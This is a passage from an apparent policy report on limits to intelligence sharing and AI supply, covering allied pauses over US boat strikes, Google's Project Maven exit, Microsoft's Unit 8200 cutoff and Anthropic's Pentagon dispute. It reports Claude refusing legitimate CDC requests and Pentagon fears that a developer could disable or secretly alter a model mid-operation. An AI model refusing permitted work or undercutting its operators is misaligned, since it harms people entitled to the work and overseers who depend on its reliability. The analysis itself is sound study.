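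Bertrand (2025), in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*, reported for CNN on 11 November that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence with the US more than a month earlier. According to anonymous sources, British officials feared that the Americans would use it to choose targets for boat strikes, and they believed that the strikes, which had killed 76 people by the time of the report, broke international law. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called the report false without explaining why, but the prime minister's office did not deny it, according to Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes*.

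The same anonymous sources told Bertrand that Canada, by contrast, would keep working with the US Coast Guard but had made clear that it did not want its intelligence used to target boats for deadly strikes. A defence ministry spokesperson said on the record that Canada's operation was "separate and distinct" from the strikes, but that statement does not confirm that Canada set a condition on the use of its intelligence.

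Colombia's restriction was the most open and the broadest. On 11 November President Gustavo Petro publicly ordered all levels of law enforcement intelligence to suspend communications with US security agencies until the boat strikes stopped (Defense News, *Colombia to suspend intelligence sharing with US over boat strikes*, 2025). Within days his interior minister, Armando Benedetti, denied that American agencies would have to stop working with Colombian ones, so the services probably did not carry out the order in full. Petro cited the human rights of the Caribbean people, but he was also in a bitter quarrel with President Trump, whose government had imposed financial sanctions on him in October.

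Michael Schmitt, Marko Milanovic and Ryan Goodman set out the legal case for stopping intelligence sharing in Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*. The Trump administration holds that it is in an armed conflict with the cartels, which would let it kill their members as combatants. The three lawyers answer that an armed conflict requires prolonged, intense violence against an organised armed group, and that smuggling drugs is not armed violence. Human rights law therefore applies, and it allows a state to kill only as a last resort against an imminent threat. The Coast Guard's record of stopping boats shows that other means exist.

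The International Court of Justice accepts as customary law that a state shares responsibility for another state's unlawful act if it knowingly helps and is bound by the same obligation. Information about a boat's position can help to destroy it. The lawyers argue that after some 20 strikes, no partner could claim not to know how Washington might use such information. They also doubt that diplomatic assurances would lower the risk enough, which would make Canada's condition a weaker protection than Britain's pause. They say they do not know whether any government acted on formal legal advice.

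The right to life is a broader principle than the privacy rules in most of the other cases, but it also limits how a state may act on information about people. In this case, if the British report is accurate, the United States lost a source of intelligence because it took a broader view of what the law allowed than its ally did. An "all lawful uses" standard doesn't solve this problem, since allies will judge lawfulness for themselves.

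Two senior Democrats on the House intelligence committee wrote to the Director of National Intelligence about these reports on 20 November. Himes and Castro (2025) said the reports, "if true", deeply concerned them, and asked how accurate they were, what damage to expect and how the agencies would limit it. The letter can help show how seriously Congress took the matter, but it does not confirm the reports because it relies on press coverage and public statements.

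### A year after the first reports

The strikes continued without the British intelligence, so the American campaign evidently did not depend on it. Euronews' *US says four killed in strike on suspected drug boat in Caribbean* (2026) reported another attack in September 2026. By October the strikes had killed more than 220 people, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch Parliament Raises Concerns Over U.S. Boat Strikes*. The strikes may have become less accurate, but outsiders cannot tell because Washington has published little evidence about who was on the boats.

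Britain also did not fully distance itself from the campaign. Overton (2026), in *UK military personnel served on US warships during Caribbean strikes*, used defence ministry records to show that British personnel served on American ships in the region during the strikes. There seems to be no official statement on whether Britain has resumed sharing information about the boats. In March 2026, the Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* still said that Britain, Canada and Colombia "may have stopped or adjusted" their sharing.

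By contrast, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, refused to add conditions to a 2000 agreement with the United States when it came up for renewal. The agreement lets American aircraft fly surveillance missions against drug smugglers from airports in Curaçao and Aruba, two Caribbean countries within the Kingdom of the Netherlands. In *US other countries should push back on lawless executions at sea* (2025), Human Rights Watch had urged partner governments to make sure they were not complicit in US killings at sea, including through shared intelligence. The Dutch government argued that the agreement allows only unarmed flights and that the Kingdom had no part in the attacks.

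Dutch parties from both the coalition and the opposition at first wanted more explanation about renewing the agreement that gives the United States access to a Curaçao airbase. When the broadcaster NOS asked them to repeat their concerns on camera, they declined and said they supported the renewal, Curaçao Chronicle reported. The Netherlands extended the agreement for five years in November 2026, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands extends US access to Curaçao airbase for Caribbean anti-drug operations* (2026). In June, the Dutch defence minister had also defended close cooperation between the Caribbean coast guard and American agencies, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch Caribbean Coast Guard Maintains Close Cooperation with United States*.

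The Netherlands let American surveillance planes keep using its airports even though its intelligence chiefs cited human rights as a reason to share less. The planes collect their own information without help from the Dutch services, but the flights could help to find a boat just as a Dutch report could. The Netherlands also needs American help against smugglers and has security worries about nearby Venezuela. When an ally's interests are strong enough, concern about human rights may reduce one kind of help without affecting another.

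### Restrictions that had nothing to do with rights

Washington also withheld intelligence for reasons unrelated to civil liberties when it suspended all intelligence sharing with Ukraine on 3 March 2025. *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration* (Okrainec, 2025) describes the decision as an attempt to push President Volodymyr Zelensky towards a 30-day ceasefire with Russia. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, publicly confirmed the pause. The United States lifted it on 11 March, after Ukraine had signalled that it was open to a ceasefire.

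The pause in American intelligence sharing lasted only about a week, but it came in the middle of a war and, by Okrainec's account, did more immediate harm than the reduction in American weapons deliveries. Ukraine relied on American intelligence to follow Russian movements and to aim precision strikes and drones, and other NATO countries could not fill the gap.

The second restriction came on 20 July, when Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, ordered the agencies to mark all information about the Russia–Ukraine peace negotiations as NOFORN, which barred sharing it even with the other Five Eyes members. The order did not affect military or diplomatic intelligence unrelated to the talks, according to unnamed officials cited in a CBS News report that Novaya Gazeta Europe summarised. Ezra Cohen, a former acting under secretary of defence for intelligence, played down the order,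 saying that the partners had always kept some information from one another when their interests differed.

A European service that shared less in late 2025 had several reasons besides human rights. American leaders had used intelligence to put pressure on Ukraine, and Hegseth had discussed plans for strikes in Yemen in a Signal group chat. According to Just Security, transatlantic sharing assumes that partners broadly agree on the threats, that their targeting laws are similar enough, and that they can trust each other to protect intelligence from leaks and political interference. The boat strikes strained the second assumption, while the leaks and the pressure on Ukraine strained the third.

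| Restriction | Best public source | Reason given | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands shares less with the US, October 2025 | Named heads of both services; their minister said relations were unchanged | Human rights; politicised intelligence | Leaks, American policy on Russia |
| Britain stops sharing on drug boats, from about October 2025 | Unnamed officials; London did not deny it, Rubio did | The strikes are unlawful | None reported |
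| Canada sets a condition on use, 2025 | Unnamed officials; the defence ministry confirmed only separate operations | Deadly strikes | None reported |
| Colombia suspends sharing, November 2025 | The president's public order, which his minister soon qualified | Human rights | Petro's quarrel with Trump |
| US suspends sharing with Ukraine, March 2025 | Named CIA director | Pressure for a ceasefire | None needed |
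| US keeps allies out of peace-talks material, July 2025 | Unnamed officials | Secrecy of the negotiations | Differences with European governments |

Only the British and Canadian restrictions point clearly to a legal limit as the cause, and the evidence for those comes mostly from anonymous officials. The named sources are better evidence, but the reasons they give are harder to separate. An ally can have more than one reason, and it may be more comfortable citing human rights in public than admitting that it expects its partner to leak.

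The American restrictions also matter for the durability argument because a country can follow every civil-liberties rule and still lose partners by being unreliable. Legal limits therefore cannot guarantee that sharing lasts, though they remove one reason to stop it, probably not the most common one.

### Effects on allied AI projects

No public report so far describes an AI project among allies that ended or shrank because of these restrictions. The closest is a warning from the Atlantic Council that countries could look for alternatives to American data platforms if they feared that the United States would use their intelligence unlawfully. The Council named no country that had done so.

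Allies continued to cooperate publicly on the security of AI systems. In December 2025, a few weeks after the reports about the boats, American cyber security agencies and their counterparts in Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and other countries issued joint guidance on using AI in industrial control systems. This was a modest test of trust, because the guidance contains no secret data and benefits every participant. A joint model trained on the partners' intercepts would need far more trust.

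The Dutch parliament has discussed dependence on American technology. In the December debate, Sneller said the services sometimes struggled to process all their data and would rely more on private companies. He asked how the government would protect that work as American firms became more involved and the line between state and business in the United States became less clear. The AIVD is building a joint digital infrastructure with the MIVD and wants to work more closely with companies and foreign partners, but it does not present this as a response to events in Washington.

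AI could also make originator control harder to apply. A shared report carries its marking, so an analyst can see whose consent is necessary. A model trained on reports from five countries produces text without these markings and may combine facts from several countries in one sentence. If a partner later withdraws its consent, engineers can delete the original report, but removing what the model learned from it is much harder and may require retraining the model. The German rule that partners must delete data on request works only if someone can find the data. An ally could avoid the problem by letting a partner's system search its reports without training on them, since the ally could end that access at any time.

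## Companies that withdrew: Google and Project Maven, Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Most technology companies work for the state by choice, just as allied services share intelligence by choice. In 2018 Google decided to give up a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video after employees protested. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit that had reportedly stored Palestinians' phone calls on its servers. Both cases involve AI directly and help test whether a government that loses a supplier also loses the capability.

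### Project Maven and the protest at Google

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Engineers trained software to mark people, vehicles and other objects in the footage. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, saw Google as the best partner available, according to Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on Maven and was interviewed in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). Google's cloud division worked on the detection algorithms. It also began building a map display, similar to Google Earth, to show soldiers the detections alongside other intelligence.

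Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed Google's role in March 2018. By early April more than 3,100 employees had signed a protest letter, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). In May Gizmodo (2018) put the number at nearly 4,000. The employees wanted Google to cancel the contract immediately and refuse all future military work. Nearly a dozen resigned, and more than 700 academics signed their own letter, The Intercept (2018) reported.

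General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, insisted that it was "not a weapons project", according to Breaking Defense (2019). Manson's research supports the employees. She told Hendrix that officials publicly denied any link to targeting, even though targeting was their aim.

The Google employees objected mainly to taking part in war, and less to the effects on privacy. A rule on how the Pentagon could use data would hardly have satisfied people who wanted no military work at all. Maven shows how much a state depends on its suppliers' approval, but it is weak evidence that civil-liberties limits can win that approval.

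### What Google gave up

On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract. Google did not promise to turn down other military work. Later that month it published a set of AI principles, which ruled out weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and technology that goes against international law and human rights. In October Google also withdrew its bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract. Fortune (2018) noted that the withdrawal seemed to fit the principles but that Google's exact reason was unclear.

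Google withdrew gradually. In March 2019, The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which a senior Google executive appeared to hedge on cutting all ties with the project. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of Manson's book, the contract ran into 2019, and the military used Google's algorithms in Afghanistan until then. The protest did not end work on the algorithms, which another company then maintained for Maven until Apple bought it in early 2020 and ended its work on the project.

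### How Maven grew without Google

Microsoft and Amazon took on work after Google left, according to Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*. For the map display, Cukor went to Palantir, a data analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan. Palantir competed with several other organisations and built a pilot version over about six months. The pilot became Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources on one screen and lets an officer spot a target and order a strike.

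An Army corps began testing the Maven Smart System for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to pass the locations of possible targets to Ukrainian forces, including 267 in one day. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a team of about 20 people using the system matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war.

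Maven is now a standing part of the US armed forces. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS puts the current number at roughly 80,000, but the estimate relies on Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. NATO bought its own version in 2025. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. The deputy secretary of defence decided in a March 2026 memo to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

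These results are far from what some current and former Pentagon officials feared in 2018. Tadjdeh reported in *Google Versus The Pentagon* that they worried Google's exit could have "disastrous effects".

### How long the withdrawal delayed Maven

There seems to be no published estimate of the delay, but the dates allow a rough one. The military kept using Google's algorithms until at least early 2020, so object detection in drone video had no obvious gap before then. Work on the map display had to start again with a new supplier, and Palantir's pilot took six months. If Google would otherwise have finished its own display on time, its withdrawal delayed Maven by perhaps six months to a year. In the trade-off model, a delay of that length removes 2% to 5% of the capability's value at a discount rate of 0.05, and 22% to 39% at a rate of 0.5.

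The real figure could be higher if Google's engineers would have improved the detection software faster than their successors did. It could also be close to zero, because Maven had other problems. When the first algorithms reached Somalia, special operations troops found them useless and disconnected them. Even after the troops started using the software again, its detections were wrong more than half the time. Manson told Hendrix that Maven remained unreliable for years.

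In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team wrote that they would have lived if the effort to put AI on drone video had not fallen behind. The argument is that better software would have warned the crew. That is possible, but it assumes that the crew lacked such software because Google left, and that the software would have recognised the civilians in time. Kraus reports no evidence for either assumption.

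Shanahan said in 2019 that it was better for the dispute to happen then than on the verge of a conflict. If Maven had lost its main supplier in the first week of the Iran war, replacing it even within six months would have been far too slow.

### Google drops its pledge

In February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public principles. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The agreement states that Google does not intend the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon.

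Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the number later reached about 1,000. That is a quarter of the number who signed in 2018, although Google's workforce has more than doubled since then. Google kept the contract and told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said employees were in a weaker position because layoffs had made them easier to replace and managers hoped AI would do some of their work. She also said that Google had made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. Competition weakened their position further. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, while Anthropic, which refused them, was in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. Google could therefore argue that refusing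 would endanger its business and would not stop the military from getting a model elsewhere.

Employees still have some influence. A backlash from staff and customers led OpenAI to promise to renegotiate parts of its Pentagon contract. But Google's refusal to work on weapons lasted less than seven years, and the company now supplies the military on terms its employees would probably have found harder to accept than the Maven contract.

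### What engineers are willing to work on

Open letters record only the people who object. In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI professionals in the American technology industry about Pentagon-funded work. Most were positive or neutral about it, and more were willing to take part if the project had humanitarian uses. So the Maven protesters probably did not speak for their whole profession, although there were enough of them to change Google's decision.

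The survey took place before the war in Ukraine and before chatbots turned AI into a mass product, so it is a poor guide to opinion in 2026. The smaller number of signatures in 2026 is also hard to interpret. Some engineers may have come to accept military work, and others may fear for their jobs. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the contract.

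After 2018 the Pentagon tried to win engineers back. It set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center with Shanahan in charge and chose humanitarian work for its first projects, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The 2020 survey suggests this was a sensible choice. In February 2020 the Pentagon also adopted five ethical principles, requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

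The principles do not appear to have changed what firms did. Microsoft and Amazon had joined Maven before the principles existed, and Google kept its ban on weapons work for another five years. Manson links the industry's change to the success of large language models, which companies were eager to sell to the military. Some companies told employees who disliked government work that they could move elsewhere in the business. The principles may have reassured individual engineers, but no one seems to have measured that.

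### Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers

Unit 8200 is Israel's signals intelligence service, similar in role to the NSA. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet and a Hebrew-language outlet reported that the unit had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, since 2022. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) explains that the unit had concluded its own systems could not hold the calls of an entire population.

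The archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes, according to a later Guardian report that the Irish Examiner carried as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Intelligence officers could play back and analyse the calls, and sources said the military had used the archive to prepare air strikes in Gaza. Azure reportedly transcribed and translated surveillance material, which officers could then compare with the output of Israel's AI targeting systems, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026).

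The archive's intelligence value is uncertain. The programme was already collecting calls when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, but the military misjudged Hamas's intentions and failed to foresee the attack.

On 15 August Microsoft (2025) opened a formal review directed by the law firm Covington & Burling and said that its standard terms forbid this kind of surveillance. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the reviewers had found evidence for parts of The Guardian's report, including the Israeli ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had therefore disabled specific storage and AI services for one unit.

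The reviewers read Microsoft's financial records, emails and other business documents, but not the stored data, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get. A supplier that may not look at a customer's data depends on others to discover violations of its ban on mass surveillance.

Microsoft had several reasons to act. Employees had been protesting for months, and 60 investors had demanded a report on human rights violations involving its products. Because the servers were in Europe, the company risked lawsuits and fines under European law, as Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* points out. The public record does not show whether concern about legality or pressure from people who thought the surveillance was wrong mattered more.

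### Where the data went

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off the services. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the calls to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions.

Berger reports that Israeli officials told local media that the unit had backed up the data and that there was "no damage to the operational capabilities of the IDF". The officials had a motive to play down the loss, and outsiders cannot check whether the unit also replaced Microsoft's AI services immediately, but there is no public sign of a long interruption.

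The dispute had larger effects on the business relationship. In May 2026 Microsoft's head in Israel left after an internal investigation into whether the local branch had been open with headquarters about the defence ministry's use of the company's systems. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* cites industry estimates that Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google in the preceding months. The ministry's contract with Microsoft is up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale.

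Microsoft published its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in June 2026. The findings had not changed since September, and the company was still selling software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation to the ministry. It promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, further reviews when circumstances change, and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns.

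A rule limiting Unit 8200 to the calls of specific suspects would have removed Microsoft's stated reason for withdrawing. It would also have ended the programme in its existing form, because the unit wanted everybody's calls. The Israeli military evidently preferred changing suppliers to accepting such a limit.

### When a government could not replace a supplier

Both customers replaced the company that withdrew before the trade-off model's break-even point of about two years. Google's rivals wanted the Pentagon's business, and Unit 8200's recorded calls were easy to copy to another cloud. AI models on classified networks are harder to replace. A company has to connect its model to protected systems and get it approved, which takes much longer than signing a contract.

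The Pentagon encountered this problem in 2026, when it fell out with Anthropic over contract limits. Anthropic's Claude was the language model inside Maven Smart System, and no other leading model was ready to replace it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said "it wasn't like I could just turn on a few other models". Google, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of them, if any, would replace Claude in Maven.

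Palantir may now be harder to replace than any model developer. It connects Maven's data sources, and tens of thousands of people use its software every day. Google left when Maven was a small project with software that often failed, so its departure is little guide to how the military would cope without Palantir today. There is no sign that Palantir wants to leave, but a bankruptcy or hostile takeover could have the same effect as a withdrawal in protest, as happened on a small scale with Apple's purchase.

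A joint refusal would also be much harder for a government to overcome than the loss of one company. Only a few firms build the most capable models, so in principle three or four of them could together deny a government access to them. But in 2026, Anthropic's competitors signed agreements after it refused. Firms that compete for the same contracts have a strong reason to accept work a rival turns down.

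Governments can also protect themselves against losing a supplier without accepting any civil-liberties limit. Michael promised that the Pentagon would never again depend on a single model. Israel chose Amazon and Google for its main government cloud contract, Nimbus, in 2021, and Globes reports that people in the industry believe the terms make it difficult for the two companies to cancel. Such measures make losing a supplier less likely or finding a new one faster. They therefore make a capability more durable and weaken the case that restraint is necessary to keep it.

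However, a military that keeps several models ready has to pay to integrate and test each one, and a contract that a firm cannot leave is useful only if a good firm will sign it. Berger warns that if companies cut off security agencies more often, the agencies may stop relying on private firms, especially foreign ones. A country without its own leading AI developers would then have to work with weaker technology.

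## Anthropic and the US Department of Defense: limits written into a contract

Unlike Google in 2018, Anthropic wanted to keep working for the US military, but only with two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. The Department of War demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. In early 2026 the disagreement led to a government-wide ban, two lawsuits and two conflicting court rulings. One of Anthropic's limits, on surveillance of Americans, resembles a civil-liberties constraint, except that a company wrote it.

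Most of the reliable facts come from the lawsuits. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts that neither side disputed. Most other accounts come from Anthropic, its competitors or the department, all of which have an interest in the outcome.

### Limits the Pentagon had already accepted

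American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 they used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Defence counterintelligence officials gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

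Anthropic's rules for this work were looser than its commercial rules. They let agencies analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and do some kinds of intelligence collection. They always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could pick out a target, decide that it may attack and launch the strike. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing either limit.

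### From a contract term to a ban

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two restrictions. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then made such a clause standard for every AI contract, which left little room for an exception. Emil Michael, the department's research chief, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, kept exchanging draft wording by email.

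On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier whose products could endanger its systems. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits.

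Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the department wanted. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave departments that relied on it six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

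The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and written, "I think we are very close here." Within two days of the notice, the department's chief information officer ordered all its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a deadline at the start of September.

### The Department's argument

The department's first argument is that power over military operations belongs to the president and the officials he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over those operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only brief supporting the government in the appeal, was more measured. He said that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

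The second point is reliability in a crisis. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An officer planning a strike can't wait for a supplier's legal team. Contract terms such as "mass surveillance" are also open to interpretation, and a commander may not know whether an operation violates them until the supplier objects.

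As an example, Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad after it took place. Media reports identified the operation as the one on 3 January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor as Palantir, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeal ruling by the news site Bot Mutiny. Michael said the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running.

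Nobody can fully inspect how a large language model reaches its answers. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom, so the company's values shape both its contracts and the model's behaviour. Michael warned in his memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation if it thought the military had gone beyond one of the company's limits. The government later argued that Anthropic could build its own judgments into a future version without telling anyone.

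The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, limits on those uses would not have prevented anything it wanted to do. It objected to a supplier having the power to set them.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes new things possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Agencies already hold or can buy a great deal of material about Americans without a warrant, but in the past they lacked the staff to read and connect it all. A model that can do so could turn scattered, lawfully obtained records into a detailed profile of almost anyone. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans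 than its user intended.

The company said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and Amodei did not claim that such weapons are always wrong. He wrote to Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and where they fail, and did not question the department's expertise in running operations. Only the surveillance limit is about civil liberties, since the weapons limit is an engineering judgment that a better model could make unnecessary.

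Anthropic also denied wanting any say over particular missions. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a specific operation. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one without such limits.

The department argued that the law already sets the limits and that a company should not add its own. Anthropic argued that the law has not caught up with AI. A purely legal standard can't settle that disagreement, because an "all lawful uses" clause permits any use the law has failed to address.

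### Had the limits ever stopped anything?

The public record contains no case in which either of Anthropic's two limits prevented a military operation, though it includes two incidents that the government relied on.

In 2025 some staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused their requests. The agency was using the commercial version, which has stricter safeguards. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the solution. The refusals did not involve surveillance or weapons, but they show that safeguards built for the public can get in the way of legitimate government work.

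The other incident was the executive's question about the operation abroad. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use of Claude, and before the ban Amodei confirmed that the company did not object to it. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Lin noted that the record does not show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the task.

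In the California case, the government stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle. Once the military has installed a model, it does not change, and Anthropic cannot reach it, alter it or shut it down. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before they approve it. The government offered no evidence against this account. The remaining worry, that a future version might contain hidden changes, applies to every developer whose models the department cannot fully inspect.

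As far as the public record shows, the two limits therefore caused almost no delay up to February 2026. The department's plans for AI were expanding quickly, though, and a limit that blocked nothing in 2025 might have blocked something important in 2028.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts, and both cases began on 9 March. Anthropic went before Lin in San Francisco to challenge the posts by Trump and Hegseth and the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a 2010 law that covers the Pentagon's most sensitive information systems. The other designation was under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Congress assigned all challenges under that law to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

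Lin had temporarily blocked the ban and the designation before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as MeriTalk quoted the order. The war with Iran was then in its second month.

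| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 (2010) | Supply chain security act (2018) |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage or subversion, which Lin read as covert | Also "manipulate", with no bad motive needed |
| Why the department acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
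| Notice to Anthropic | Due beforehand | Afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin decided the case without a trial because the important facts were undisputed. She ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

On free speech, Lin asked whether the government would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly, and concluded that it would not. The limits had been in place for two years while officials praised the company, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. In his memorandum, Michael gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The president and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media the day after Amodei's statement, before the department had formally assessed the risk. She treated this as unlawful retaliation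 under the First Amendment.

She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process. It had labeled an American company a danger to national security and cut it off from federal work without warning it or letting it respond. With advance notice, Anthropic could have explained that it had no remote access to Claude.

Lin held that the 2010 law targets hidden sabotage by hostile actors and does not cover a supplier who openly insists on a contract term. The department had also skipped steps that the law and its own regulations require. Hegseth had not explained to Congress which milder measures he had considered. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all commercial ties with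 the company.

Lin objected to the punishment, but her ruling left the department free to choose another AI supplier if it disliked a product's limits.

### The appeals court's ruling

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The difference starts with the wording of the 2018 law, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its use. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does manipulate Claude, since it trains the model not to do certain things. He accepted that Anthropic's intentions are noble, but Bot Mutiny quotes his opinion that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

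The majority gave little weight to the point that Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is installed. Katsas wrote that the department will need new versions and that Anthropic shapes each of them in training. Compelled cooperation therefore has a practical limit, because an AI developer has to keep building the product, and the state would depend on its goodwill even if a law forced it to deliver.

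The majority found that Hegseth could cut ties completely and did not have to check every contractor's use of Claude for a milder solution. It held that the department had given Anthropic a fair chance to respond after the exclusion, and noted that Hegseth had considered the company's objections and rejected them on 3 June. It agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the company was excluded because it refused a term the department considered essential.

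Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that the law covers only deceptive and subversive acts. She wrote that it was not meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the same label.

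The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older, narrower law. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on why the government acted. They differ partly because Lin judged the whole campaign, including the president's post and the attempted boycott, while the appeals court judged only the exclusion from the department's supply chain. Retaliation is easier to see in a ban that covers agencies with no role in national security than in a military department's refusal to buy from a company that rejected its terms. But the evidence behind both designations overlapped heavily, and Lin relied on Michael's memorandum as well as the posts.

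### After the rulings

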